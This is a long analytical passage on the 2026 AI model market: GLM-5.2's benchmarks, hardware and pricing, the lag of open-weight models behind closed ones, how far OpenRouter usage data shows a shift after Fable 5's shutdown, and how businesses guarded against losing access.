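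Gaps of a few points mean little because scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Opus 4.8 scores higher on Terminal-Bench when both models use a harness called Terminus-2. In a second comparison on the same card, using the best reported harness for each model, GLM-5.2 leads by 82.7 to 78.9. The card also lists a Terminal-Bench score of 63.5 for Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.1, while *GLM 5*, the project's GitHub page, lists 62.0.

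GLM-5.2 seems especially sensitive to its harness. *Prime Agent* (2026), an August paper about a new harness, includes long-context tests of three models, each in two setups. On OOLONG, where a model has to combine information scattered across a text of 128,000 tokens, GLM-5.2 scored 0.70 in one setup and 0.42 in the other. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 0.90 in both. On EmulatorBench, a long coding task, GLM-5.2 beat Opus 5 by 0.21 to 0.05 in one setup but scored zero in the other. The million-token context works, but the model may not make equally good use of everything in it.

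Practitioners were more impressed than one would expect from these scores alone. Proximal said GLM-5.2 was the first model to really narrow the large gap separating Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else, 赵 reports in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*. Lambert thought it was the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in programming tools, and he compared the reaction to the one DeepSeek's R1 received in early 2025. He considers benchmarks "half dead", so he bases his praise on use and on the opinions of people he trusts. That gives it some value, since a model can do well on tests and still be tiresome to work with.

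### Why GLM-5.2 did not replace Fable 5

Most of Zhipu's comparisons are with Opus 4.8, which the government never restricted. A customer who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could go back to Opus 4.8 the same evening, without changing supplier. GLM-5.2 offered that customer roughly the same performance as Opus 4.8, at a lower price and with less risk of another shutdown.

Fable 5 rated clearly higher than GLM-5.2 on Code Arena, where people compare web pages built by two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into chess-style Elo ratings. Digital Applied (2026) lists Fable 5 at 1,654, GLM-5.2 at 1,595 and Opus 4.8 at 1,561. By the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 about 58% of the time, and GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.8 about 55% of the time.

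The difference looks larger in office work. On AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Fable 5 also ranked above GLM-5.2 on FrontierSWE, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported on June 17. But GLM-5.2 ranked above Fable 5 on Design Arena, though Lambert notes that designers have mixed opinions of that ranking.

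The shutdown also improved GLM-5.2's place in the rankings. 智东西 put the model second on Code Arena overall and first among models that people could use, while 凤凰网科技 mentioned only the first place. Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 third among available models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was the first time a Chinese model had reached the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 therefore owed some of its publicity in June to Fable 5 being offline, which raised its rankings and left frightened customers looking for a substitute.

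### How many graphics cards it takes

Each parameter is a number, and the memory a model needs depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. Zhipu's original file uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

753 billion × 2 bytes = 1,506 gigabytes (GB)

This matches the 1.51 terabytes that Willison reported. Storing each number in 8 bits halves the requirement to 753 GB, and using 4 bits reduces it to about 377 GB. This rounding, called quantisation, reduces accuracy, usually only a little at 8 bits and more at 4.

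The table shows how many cards it takes just to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, its successor the H200 has 141 GB, and AMD's MI300X has 192 GB. The RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 GB.

| Precision | Memory | H100 | H200 | MI300X | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,506 GB | 19 | 11 | 8 | 48 |
| 8-bit | 753 GB | 10 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

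These figures are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which grows with context length and the number of simultaneous users. Data-centre servers usually hold eight GPUs. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit version leaves about 375 GB free. Zhipu's model card lists this configuration among others. The original 16-bit version would fit on eight MI300X GPUs, but with only 30 GB to spare it would be of little use for long tasks.

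A server with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs someone to run it. A bank or a large software company can afford this. A small firm could fit a 4-bit copy on three H200s, or run it slowly on a workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory, but would have to check whether the model was still good enough for its work at the lower precision.

### What a typical job costs

Suppose a company wants an agent to go through a large body of code, reading 10 million tokens and writing 2 million. Zhipu charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, so GLM-5.2 costs:

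10 × $1.40 + 2 × $4.40 = $22.80

The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30, gives $110. The table's prices for Opus 4.8, $5 and $25, are assumed to be the same as those Anthropic set for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The table also includes Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

| Model | 10 million tokens in | 2 million tokens out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $10.00 | $12.00 | $22.00 |
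| GLM-5.2 | $14.00 | $8.80 | $22.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (assumed price) | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $50.00 | $60.00 | $110.00 |

GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much as Sol for this job. The technology site Dataconomy, citing VentureBeat, put it at about a sixth of the cost of GPT-5.5. The ratio depends on the mix of tokens, because GLM-5.2's price advantage is largest on output. With equal amounts of input and output, Sol would also cost six times as much as GLM-5.2.

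Open models are not always cheaper. Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, costs slightly less than GLM-5.2 for this job. Luna is the weakest of OpenAI's three models, so GLM-5.2 may well be the better value. But a company that cared only about price no longer had to leave OpenAI once Luna became available to the public on July 9.

Agents often resend the same text at every step, and Zhipu charges only $0.26 per million tokens for input it has already processed. If 8 million of the 10 million input tokens were repeats, the GLM-5.2 job would cost $13.68. OpenAI and Anthropic also discount repeated input, so Zhipu's discount doesn't necessarily widen the price gap.

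A model with a lower price per token may not be cheaper to use if it needs more tokens, or more attempts, to finish the same work. GLM-5.2 would have to use almost five times as many tokens as Sol before it cost more. Failures are a bigger concern. On tasks as hard as those in SWE-Marathon, where Opus 4.8 scores twice as high, a company might need two attempts with GLM-5.2 where Opus needs one. The tokens would still cost less than half as much, but an engineer would have to notice that the first attempt had failed, and an hour of an engineer's time can easily cost more than the whole job.

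At these prices, few companies would run GLM-5.2 themselves to save money. Through the API, $300,000 pays for about 13,000 jobs of this size. A company with fewer jobs than that would buy its own server mainly to control its data or to guard against being cut off.

### How far open models are behind

In June, Lambert estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by asking when one of them had first reached the same level. He chose Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on November 24, 2025, because it was the first model he had found really useful as an agent in Claude Code. GLM-5.2's weights came out 204 days later, or a little under seven months. This fits the common estimate that Chinese open models trail American closed ones by six to nine months. Lambert was surprised, because he had expected the gap to grow as American companies bought more computing power. But his choice of Opus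 4.5 was a personal judgement, and choosing a different closed model could easily change the result by a couple of months.

US and Chinese developers have both released stronger models since. *RealCLI* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through typed commands, dates Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 to July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to August. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training.

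The latest estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models differ by about a factor of two. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap at six to seven months on October 16.

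Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, which cover general work such as reasoning and coding, whereas Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. A developer with limited computing power will probably concentrate on the abilities that customers pay for and popular rankings measure, and finding software flaws is only a small part of those. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, which can make a visible difference because the estimated gap shrinks when somebody publishes a good open model and grows again when a closed developer responds. Raschka also compared open models only with closed ones that the public can use. If he had made the same calculation in late June, Fable 5 would have dropped out of the comparison and open models would have suddenly seemed to catch up.

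Raschka's figure implies that, for general work, the best open model in early December matched the best closed model of early September. Fable 5 had been back on sale since July 1, so an open model had probably reached its level by early December, at least on these benchmarks. Tang Jie seems to have been right when he predicted in June that "open-weight Fable capabilities will be here sooner than Q1 2027".

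Some of this progress has come from larger models that need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2. Even at 4 bits, its weights take up 1,400 GB, too much for a server with eight H200s, and at 16 bits they would need 40 H200s. A company that bought one server to run GLM-5.2 could not run Kimi K3 on it.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, the ability that worried officials in June. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models in mid-October were at the level closed models had reached between mid-March and mid-April, before Fable 5 existed. If the gap stayed the same, open models would match Fable 5's hacking abilities between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

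## What the OpenRouter usage figures show

AFP backed its account of an open-source surge with one set of usage figures. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, according to Hürriyet Daily News. These figures are good evidence of a shift towards cheaper models, most of them Chinese. They do little to show that the restrictions caused the shift, since it began months before June 12 and slowed while Fable 5 was offline.

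### How OpenRouter counts tokens

OpenRouter counts the input and output tokens for every request it passes on. In December 2025 it served more than 5 million developers and offered over 300 models, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

Most of the tokens now come from agents. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to them, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents resend much of the same text at every step, and OpenRouter counts it every time. If an agent takes 100 steps with a 50,000-token file in its context, that file adds 5 million tokens to the count. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

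OpenRouter's figures leave out traffic that doesn't pass through it, including developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, self-hosted models and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter at 1–2% of the world's tokens and adds that its users lean towards open models. This estimate is rough, but other platforms can clearly be very large. The programming tool OpenCode said it processed 8 trillion tokens with DeepSeek V4 Flash on August 1 alone, according to 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. That is about as many as OpenRouter averaged per day that week across all its models.

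OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, often by editing one line of code, whereas a bank with a yearly contract may need months. So if the shutdown pushed businesses towards open models, the effect should appear among OpenRouter's customers before it appears in most other places, though its figures don't include companies that chose to host the models themselves.

### What the Chinese and American totals include

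The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) uses OpenRouter's data to publish weekly totals for Chinese and American models. Other outlets often repeat these totals as if they covered every model from each country, which cannot be right. For October 5 to 11, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models, up 51% in a week, and 19.0 trillion for American models, up 17%. Those increases add up to about 32 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's total rose by only 3.6%, or about 6 trillion.

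The Chinese and American totals seem to cover only the top nine models on the leaderboard. *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六* (宋, 2026) lists Chinese models in the first six places and the ninth for June 29 to July 5. It gives volumes for all of these except the sixth-place model, and they add up to 21.09 trillion tokens. The Chinese total was 23.45 trillion, which would leave 2.36 trillion for sixth place. That is consistent with the ranking, since the fifth-place model had 2.58 trillion. The American total of 4.28 trillion is about right for the models in seventh and eighth place. The nine models together account for 59% of that week's tokens, and the other 41% is not counted in either country's total.

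A model that enters the top nine adds its whole volume to its country's total, even if its use barely grew that week. Step 3.7 Flash, a Chinese model, entered the list in the week to July 5 with 1.55 trillion tokens. Its use had grown by 2%, but its entry accounted for half of the reported 15% rise in Chinese use.

The total also falls when a model drops off the list. The American total fell by 68% in the week of July 20 to 26, when only one American model was left on the list, according to 每日经济新闻's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026). It nearly doubled the week after. The total counts only listed models, and American companies did not actually lose two thirds of their traffic and regain much of it within two weeks.

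Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter without revealing who made it, which also makes usage by country harder to measure. Owl Alpha ranked fourth in late June, but the paper did not count it for either country. It turned out to come from the Chinese company Meituan. In September, an unidentified model called Space Bunny Alpha processed nearly 14 trillion tokens in its first few days, according to China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026). All the listed American models together processed about as many that week.

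### The shift before June

Chinese models were ahead well before the order. Yicai counted the week ending November 22 as the 30th in a row in which they led American models. Yicai Global's earlier article, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), listed the week ending September 13 as the 20th. By both counts, the streak began in the week ending May 3, almost six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

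Chinese models first overtook American ones in weekly usage in February, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026), which attributes the lead to price. But Chu quotes a CNBC figure of only 6–13% for Chinese models that month, so the date of the first lead is uncertain. In the week of March 30, Chinese models took all top six places, according to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Since February 8, they have also handled over 30% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens every week, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* (宋, 2026).

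The share of open-weight models from all countries followed a similar path. OpenRouter puts it at 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. On June 2, ten days before the order, the venture capitalist Tunguz put it at 69.1%. He counted only models he could identify as open or closed, so his figure may not be strictly comparable with OpenRouter's. If the two are roughly comparable, about four fifths of the year's rise came before the government imposed any restrictions.

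AFP's figures fit this history. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, cites a report by the research firm Exponential View that puts the three American companies' share at 72% in June 2025 and, like AFP, at 33% in June 2026. If both outlets used the same data, the share fell 17 points between June 2025 and January 2026 and another 22 by June, so the decline got faster in 2026. But 宋's article appeared on June 29, so the June figure can include at most about two weeks after the order.

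### The weeks around the order

The table shows weekly totals in trillions of tokens. The figures for May 25 to 31 and July 13 to 19 are calculated from the percentage changes reported a week later. "Listed" means in the top nine.

| Week | All models | Listed Chinese models | Weekly change, Chinese | Listed US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–24 | 28.9 | – | – | – |
| May 25–31 | 31.8 | 11.1 | – | 4.2 |
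| June 1–7 | 36.1 | 14.2 | +27% | 3.2 |
| June 8–14 | 44.6 | 18.4 | +30% | 5.7 |
| June 15–21 | 46.7 | 18.8 | +2% | 5.8 |
| June 22–28 | 46.7 | 20.4 | +8% | 4.3 |
| June 29–July 5 | 46.7 | 23.5 | +15% | 4.3 |
| July 6–12 | 54.6 | 27.6 | +18% | 6.3 |
| July 13–19 | 62.2 | 36.1 | +31% | 7.3 |
| July 20–26 | 58.0 | 33.0 | −9% | 2.3 |
| July 27–August 2 | 56.8 | 28.1 | −15% | 4.4 |
| August 3–9 | 69.0 | 34.3 | +22% | 9.2 |

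Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the evening of Friday, June 12, so the week of June 8 to 14 came almost entirely before the shutdown. In the two weeks to June 14, use of the listed Chinese models grew by an average of 29% a week. Over the next three weeks, when Fable 5 was offline for all but the last few days, the average was 8%. It rose to 24% in the two weeks after that, when Fable 5 was back and anyone could use GPT-5.6. If the restrictions had caused a surge, growth should generally have sped up while Fable 5 was offline and slowed after it returned.

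The growth in early June came from the launch of M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. M3 reached 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week, according to *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5* (宋, 2026). A week later it was at 4.3 trillion, according to *18.42万亿Token，中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

GLM-5.2 is the model most likely to have gained from the shutdown. It entered the top nine in the week of June 22 with 2.11 trillion tokens, 66% more than the week before. This implies that it processed about 1.27 trillion in the week of June 15, when it was not yet on the list. That was more than half of OpenRouter's total growth in the first full week after the order. If GLM-5.2 and Step 3.7 Flash are also counted in the week before each joined the list, growth in the use of Chinese models over the three weeks comes to about 9%, 2% and 7%, still far below the rate of early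 June.

New models usually attract a burst of testing, as Tunguz also observed, and GLM-5.2's burst was not unusually large. Its second-week volume was less than half of M3's, and M3's second week came before any restriction. GLM-5.2 was at 3.19 trillion tokens by July 12 and had fallen to 2.89 trillion three weeks later. M3 may have been cheaper or better suited to routine work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shutdown brought GLM-5.2 no customers, but GLM-5.2's volume can be explained without the shutdown.

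Combined usage of Chinese models other than GLM-5.2 did not grow, going from 18.4 trillion tokens in the week of the order to 18.3 trillion two weeks later. That total excludes Owl Alpha, whose usage may have grown during this time. However, a company worried about losing access would be unlikely to choose an anonymous test model, and OpenRouter removed Owl Alpha on July 1.

Some of the people who lost Fable 5 seem to have stayed with Anthropic. In the first full week after the order, use of Claude Opus 4.8 rose 36%, to 1.69 trillion tokens, according to *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026). Opus 4.8 gained slightly more tokens than all the listed Chinese models combined. It had come out only two weeks before the order, so part of the rise was probably normal for a new model.

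The American total did fall by 26%, or 1.51 trillion tokens, in the following week, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list that week, which could explain the whole fall. Sonnet had been ninth, just behind Opus 4.8, so it could have had up to 1.69 trillion tokens. The listed total could therefore have fallen even if Sonnet's customers used it as much as before, so the fall isn't clear evidence that customers were belatedly leaving American suppliers.

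### Free trials and price cuts in July

The release of a free model explains the growth in July more simply than a delayed reaction to the shutdown does, although businesses do need time to test a new model. Tencent released its Hy3 model on July 6 and made it free on OpenRouter until July 21 (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). The free version immediately ranked first, with 6.13 trillion tokens. Without it and the preview version that ranked fourth a week earlier, the total for Chinese models grew by at most 6% that week, instead of the reported 18%.

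In the next week Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was the largest identifiable source of growth, rising from about 6 trillion tokens to over 9 trillion. It then lost 40% of its volume in the last week of July, and by August 2 the Chinese total had fallen back to about its July 12 level. Companies that had moved because they no longer trusted American suppliers would presumably have stayed longer.

Free models had topped the chart before. A free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus led in the week of March 30, with 4.6 trillion tokens. Tencent's Hy3 preview came out in late April with a free trial and took first place about two weeks later, according to Longport's *Hy3 preview launched for two weeks, Token calls increased tenfold*. The unbroken Chinese lead therefore began with a promotion. On OpenCode, 5 trillion of the 8 trillion DeepSeek tokens on August 1 came from free trial allowances.

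These customers respond strongly to price. Less than three weeks after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, 每日经济新闻 reported on August 3. Luna's volume rose more than fivefold in a week, to 1.95 trillion tokens, and more than doubled again the week after. By the week of September 7 it was first on the platform with 18.2 trillion tokens, about 50 times its volume in late July. Luna is a closed American model that OpenAI had held back at the government's request only two months earlier, and buyers who had become afraid of closed American models would not have made it the most used.

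Luna also shows how unstable the gap between the countries is. Listed Chinese models processed 3.2 times as many tokens as American ones in the week of the Anthropic order and 2.8 times as many in the week of September 7. 宋 (2026) reported in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* that the ratio was 4.7 only a week later, after DeepSeek had released the cheap V4.1-Flash. A comparison of two single weeks can therefore show the Chinese lead growing or shrinking, depending on which weeks are chosen.

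### Tokens, money and lost customers

A company's share of tokens can fall without it losing customers. Suppose a software firm uses 100 million tokens a month of a closed model, at $5 per million. It then sets up an agent to sort its records, a job nobody did before, and runs it on an open model that costs $0.10 per million. Later it also tries a free model.

| | Closed model | Open model | Free model | Closed share of tokens | Closed share of spending |
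|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million ($500) | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| With the agent | 100 million ($500) | 200 million ($20) | – | 33% | 96% |
| With the free trial | 100 million ($500) | 200 million ($20) | 300 million ($0) | 17% | 96% |

The closed model's developer earns $500 a month throughout. The model's share of tokens has fallen by five sixths, although the firm has not moved any tasks away from it.

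OpenRouter's real figures are similar. In November, closed models handled about a quarter of the tokens but received nearly three quarters of the money, so each closed token brought in roughly eight to ten times as much as an open one. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a snapshot from April 14, had already found that expensive models took most of the spending and cheap ones most of the tokens.

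A token also doesn't represent a fixed amount of money or work. Yicai reports that about 90% of V4.1-Flash's volume is repeated input, which is discounted to about $0.006 per million tokens. The model processed 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of September 14. If the same proportion applied that week, customers paid about $85,000 for 14.2 trillion of those tokens. V4.1-Flash also wrote about 89,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 62,000 for its predecessor. A customer who switched from DeepSeek's old version to the new one could therefore generate over 40% more output tokens for the same work.

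Volume has also grown much faster than revenue on OpenRouter as a whole. Between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold. When the total grows this quickly, a developer can lose a lot of share and still sell far more than before. A company whose share fell from 55% to 33% would process the same number of tokens if the total grew by two thirds. OpenRouter's weekly total grew more than eightfold between the first week of December, when it was 5.4 trillion tokens, and mid-June. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore almost certainly processed more tokens there in June than in January.

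AFP's share covers only three companies, so it leaves out other closed models such as Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was the most-used model on OpenRouter in early December, with 12% of all tokens. The American totals also include some open-weight models. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, supplied almost a third of the American total in the week of July 6. The decline of the big three and the Chinese lead are therefore only rough guides to how much open models are used.

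### How much the restrictions can explain

The growth of agents and the fall in prices explain most of the shift. Agents overtook people in token use in the first week of February, the same month that Chinese models first took the lead, according to Cheng. At the start of the year, developers paid $1.00 per million tokens for agents and $0.82 for human use. By November they paid $0.12 and $0.41. Because an agent uses so many tokens, its owner has a strong reason to look for a cheap model that is good enough. According to OpenRouter, only a few AI companies had models that could do agent work well in January and February, but open-weight models caught up during the year.

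Analysts gave similar reasons. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, said simple tasks such as copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet don't need the most capable models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said rising AI costs had made Chinese models much more attractive to American companies. By July 18, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) was describing the move to cheaper Chinese models as already under way. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai that interest among large foreign technology companies had accelerated from May to June. The shutdown may explain part of that acceleration, but Xiong dated its start to May and cited value for money.

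The order probably caused only a small part of the 22-point fall that AFP reported. GLM-5.2 processed about 3.4 trillion of the 174 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled between June 1 and June 28, or 2%. Even if all of GLM-5.2's tokens came from customers who left Google, Anthropic or OpenAI because of the order, they would account for at most about 2 of the 22 points if AFP's June share covers the whole month, or 4.5 if it covers only the last full week. The true number is probably well below either, since many people will have tried GLM-5.2 because it was new, cheap and good at programming. This estimate assumes that the order sent nobody to other open models, but the volumes of the listed ones give little sign that it did.

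It is harder to tell how much the shutdown contributed to the long rise after June. It may have made some developers more willing to try an open model months later, but the weekly totals cannot separate that effect from those of dozens of launches and price changes. However, the open-weight share grew more slowly after June than before it, so there is no acceleration for the restrictions to explain.

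Spending records for the same businesses over time would be better evidence than token counts, because they would show whether Fable 5's former customers cut their payments to Anthropic.

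## How businesses responded and what they had to weigh

The shutdown unsettled both startup founders whom AFP interviewed for its July 9 article. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the AI music company Stems Labs, said he realised when Fable 5 disappeared that it was "almost like a drug", according to Hürriyet Daily News. He called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. He added that a large company might once have chosen a single AI developer, but now "no one buys only one".

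AFP did not report that either founder had moved any work to an open model. Other companies did move work to open models, and several had decided to do so before June 12.

### Decisions before and after the order

Just before the shutdown, in May and June, Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant for email and meetings, moved most of its agents' traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open model. Lindy engineer Škvorc described the move in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (2026), dated June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Costs on the migrated traffic fell by about 90%. "You do not need God to write your emails," he wrote. Lindy still runs Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a task needs a more capable model.

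The crypto exchange Coinbase had also started looking for cheaper models before the order. On June 7, *The Substitution Wave in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) quoted the company as saying it was "working hot on routing prompts to cheaper models". On June 26, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, according to EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. Engineers could still choose other models. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* made the change sound more final, reporting that Armstrong had moved the company to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, after Coinbase had already begun looking for a model like it.

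Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, chose a Chinese model even earlier. In March it released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Within a day, a developer found in the software's logs that it was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to 王 (2026) in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*.

Two companies that serve lawyers announced their use of open models in August, well after the order. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It trained Kimi K3 further on legal work and said the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Kimi K3 only came out in July, so Harvey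 must have chosen it after the shutdown. But Tunguz had already listed Harvey on June 7 among the companies substituting cheaper open models for closed ones.

### Price, control and the fear of losing access

Price is the best documented motive. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The Decoder reported that Uber, which has acknowledged using Chinese models internally, had overspent its full-year 2026 AI budget by May. Armstrong said Coinbase's various measures had cut its AI spending nearly in half.

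In KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, Nikkei Asia argued that the risk of another sudden shutdown had led more companies to adopt Chinese models. That may be true, but Nikkei Asia reported a motive for only one company, Coinbase, which was reacting to rising fees.

Companies may want control over a model even if they aren't worried about US restrictions. Thomson Reuters' technology chief, Joel Hron, compared using someone else's model to renting a house and training one's own to buying it, according to 王. A tenant gets a roof and repairs but builds up no property. Hron also argued that a company can start from a strong open model, specialise it deeply and get good results at lower cost. Nolan adds that open models give companies more assurance that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. 王 thinks Harvey had another reason, because OpenAI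 and Anthropic are both moving into legal work and could become its competitors. Harvey hasn't said this, but it would be a sensible worry for any company that buys the models it depends on from a possible rival.

Companies that switched because they feared losing access are harder to find. Yash Patel runs Applied Compute, which helps companies build their own models, so he benefits when they want to do so. Just after the shutdown, he said he had heard more interest in avoiding a single supplier in the past month than in the whole previous year, according to 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, though most of that month came before June 12. In a prediction made four days after the order, the analyst Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria.

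In these accounts, no executive at Lindy, Coinbase, Cursor, Thomson Reuters or Harvey cites the shutdown as the reason for switching. Fear of a shutdown may still have influenced companies that announced nothing, especially any that only tested a backup.

### How many businesses moved

The finance company Ramp publishes monthly figures on its American customers' AI spending, based on card payments and invoices. These figures come closer than token counts to showing whether businesses stopped paying for closed models.

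Ramp measures interest in open models by counting customers of "model-serving platforms", which offer hundreds of models, including open and Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that bought AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share was 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. It rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June and about 0.3 points a month afterwards, so if the shutdown sped up the move to open models, the effect on this measure was tiny.

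Most of these businesses kept their closed models. In June, 93.2% of the platforms' customers also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. The median platform customer spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI buyer. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that cheap models let such companies do more with AI instead of spending less on it.

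The measure could overcount or undercount companies using open models. The platforms also sell closed models, and some of their customers may use only those. Ramp would probably miss a company that ran Qwen on its own servers or through its existing cloud account. Large companies would most likely choose one of those options, and Ramp's customers may not represent large companies well anyway.

### Ways to guard against another shutdown

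In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester called the instinct to simply buy a foreign model "understandable and wrong", because a European or Chinese supplier depends on another government. It advised clients to use software that can send work to different models, test fallback models in advance, and list every process that depends on one particular model. It still suggested exploring foreign suppliers as backups and running some models locally.

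Forrester also thought the June shutdown itself had done little damage to large companies. A model in use for a year would be much harder to replace.

| Option | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Second closed supplier | One developer fails, raises prices or receives an order | The government restricts several developers at once |
| Routing among several models | Engineers have to rewrite software during an emergency | The fallback does the work badly, or the router itself fails |
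| Open model on a cloud host | The developer withdraws the model or changes it | The host cuts off the customer or stops offering the model |
| Self-hosting | Any outside company cuts off access | The company's own hardware fails, or the weights contain flaws |

Many businesses already have a second closed supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that in August, 6.4% of Ramp's AI-buying customers used model-serving platforms, or 3.6% of all its business customers, which implies that about 56% of the businesses bought some AI. Since 43.8% of all businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, at least 27% must have paid both, or about half of the AI buyers. Michels exaggerated when he said that no one buys only one, but having two suppliers is common. A second supplier would have helped on June 12. Relying on both companies looked less safe two weeks later, when the government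 asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well, although customers of both kept all the older models.

Routing lets a company switch to a second supplier at short notice. Coinbase's engineers, for example, send their requests through a single internal gateway, so the company can change the default model in one place. But a prompt that works well with one model can fail with another. Škvorc describes how his team at Lindy prepared for a planned switch by replaying real tasks on several models and adjusting the prompts until DeepSeek scored about as well as the old setup. The team then moved a small share of users across and checked for weeks whether people used the product less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had also done well on the replayed tasks, but when Lindy tried it on real users, one of them said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. A company that waits until a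 shutdown to try its fallback model will not have time for this testing.

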